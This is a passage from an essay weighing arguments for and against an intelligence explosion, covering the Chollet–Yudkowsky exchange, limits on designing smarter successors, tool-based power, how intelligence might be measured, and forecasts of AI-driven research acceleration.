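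Chollet also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of its great problems. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains have nearly the same design. If a complex new ability needed ten genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, too few for evolution to favour the combination strongly. Einstein's brain therefore had much the same design as everyone else's, and we can learn little from his limits about a very different kind of mind. Similarly, the fact that even the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket doesn't mean that humans can't.

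That answer is enough to refute Chollet's inference, but it doesn't show that power rises in proportion to intelligence. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may come from sharing knowledge through language.

No human has designed anything more intelligent than a human, and Chollet expected the same limit to apply to AI systems. He thought civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI over a long period, but that such an AI could then develop one greater than itself "no more than any of us can." Yudkowsky asked why a larger and faster mind, perhaps specialised in programming, should not get more done than the whole of human civilisation. A crowd does not always outperform one strong mind. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, beat a team of thousands of players who coordinated online.

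The workforce version largely avoids this dispute because it compares an AI company's millions of AI copies with the whole human research community. If civilisation can build a superhuman AI, Chollet needs a separate reason why a comparable number of AIs doing research could not.

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, supports Chollet's side with a formal argument. He considers idealised agents that only prove statements, for ever, and ranks them by the ordinals (numbers that continue the count past infinity) they can recognise. An agent that knows another's code, and knows that everything the other believes is true, can write a program that lists every ordinal the other would recognise. It can then use that list to define a larger ordinal, so it ranks higher. Such an agent therefore cannot design another that ranks above it while knowing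 both the new agent's code and that everything the new agent believes is true.

The proof restricts very little in practice, because AI developers know their models' code but have no guarantee that the models are always right. Like the Löbian obstacle, the result limits what a designer can know about a superior successor but leaves open whether the designer can build one.

Chollet's last argument was that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks and tend to improve linearly. He gave science as the closest example, since he thought physics made no more progress between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950. He was more moderate in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, where he accepts that self-improvement is real but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. More recently, Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argued similarly that models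 are getting better at each narrow task in building AI, but that adding more agents brings more repetition and waste.

Yudkowsky replied that world output has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's claim that no complex real-world system can grow that way. He broadly accepted that recent science has progressed linearly but blamed human bureaucracy. He also rejected Chollet's statement that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". He guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, progress might be fifty times as fast.

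World output has grown exponentially, which refutes the general claim but is still slower than an explosion requires. METR's findings also count against Chollet's view of AI research, provided AI labour caused the speed-up at Anthropic. His point about bottlenecks has held up best, and economists are still trying to measure them. But he did not show that bottlenecks would stop progress near the human level, and Yudkowsky offered little evidence that a machine would avoid the waste he saw in human science.

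### Power that comes from tools

People today have far more power than their ancestors had ten thousand years ago, though their brains are much the same. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) use "techne" to mean the ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technology. They argue that techne varies much more from person to person than intelligence does, so machines would probably take a long time to overtake human techne.

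Bostrom expected a machine to go quickly from the intelligence of a dull person to that of Einstein. But someone with a stone axe is enormously far behind a team with a chip factory in tools and know-how, and a machine that could outthink everyone on the team would still have to obtain or build the factory.

This is a good reason to expect physical power to lag behind intelligence, but it is less convincing for AI research, where many of the tools are programs that a company can copy in seconds. The history of techne also weakens the idea that great changes require superhuman minds. If people with ordinary brains could get from stone axes to chip factories, very many human-level AI systems might transform the world even if none were more intelligent than a person.

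### What "a thousand times as intelligent" could mean

Some defenders have specified how far machines would surpass humans. *Against the singularity hypothesis* quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set the minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Thorstad asks what such a multiple would measure.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and they see no principled way to weight those goals and environments. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics, 90 in programming and 20 in negotiation, while another scores 60 in all three. With equal weights, the first averages 67 and the second 60. If negotiation counts for half, the first averages 55 and the second still averages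 60. They write that without an agreed way to rank such systems, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially".

Agreeing on how to rank systems by ability would not be enough either. Suppose the best systems score 10, 100, 10,000 and 100 million in four successive years, which is much faster than exponential growth. On a logarithmic scale, the same systems score 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Ord points out that a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time still does so after this conversion, but growth that is merely faster than exponential may not remain so. Most defenders now expect an intelligence explosion of the second kind, so whether it counts as accelerating can depend on the units.

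Chollet now defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*. A program that needs a million games to learn what a person learns in ten may play better than the person, but it is less intelligent by this definition. A company could therefore greatly increase its models' skills through more training without making them more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

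Superintelligence is still a meaningful concept. Bostrom defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system much better than people at nearly everything would rank above them under almost any reasonable weighting of abilities. "A thousand times" also makes sense for particular quantities, such as speed, cost or the number of copies, but a thousandfold change in any of these need not make a mind a thousand times as intelligent.

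### How much room there is above us

An efficiency measure has a natural upper limit. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell quotes a later post in which Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". Towell agrees that intelligence is not like height but thinks Chollet is mostly wrong. A bound is reasonable for learning from data, since even a perfect reasoner would need about 300 flips to estimate the bias of Yudkowsky's 73 per cent coin to within five percentage points. But nobody knows how close people come to the best possible learner on harder problems. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could also still think faster and remember more.

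Extra ability also helps little with some problems. If errors in a forecast double every day, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days. Ord lists such unpredictable systems and the need to do experiments among the limits that even an ideal reasoner would face.

He thinks an explosion could stop well before those limits. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of other designs. Training data may lack information that people never write down. Hutter adds that today's computers are very far from the limits set by physics. Physics therefore gives little reason to expect a ceiling near the human level, but a ceiling set by data or current methods could be much closer.

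### The claim without a scale

Counting the tasks that AI can do is one way to avoid measuring intelligence. But the share of human tasks can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can show that AI has caught up with people but not how far it has surpassed them. To show how far, the list would have to include problems from many fields that people have tried and failed to solve. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is one example, but it comes from mathematics, where a program can often check a proof.

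*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* measures AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would be needed to make the same contribution. It argues that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade. At that pace, the first moon landing would have come within four years of the first nonstop flight across the Pacific.

The paper's estimate starts from two trends. The computing available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running them falls about tenfold, so the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year. If AI did as much research as all human researchers one year, it would do 25 times as much the next, and the combined research effort of humans and AI would rise thirteenfold. Progress would speed up by less. If output rose only with the square root of effort, for example, progress would be about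 3.6 times as fast. The paper forecasts larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in fields that rely on slow or expensive experiments.

Researchers can test this claim without agreeing on what intelligence is, and it would matter enormously if true. It is weaker than Good's claim, because human-level systems might do everything it describes by being numerous and fast.

Anyone who thinks human researchers would build a superhuman mind within a century should expect one within ten years if AI systems did a century of AI research in that time. But AI systems might not be able to do all of that research. A century of human research would also bring new chip factories, large experiments and experience of the world, and a sudden increase in AI labour on today's chips would supply much less of these.
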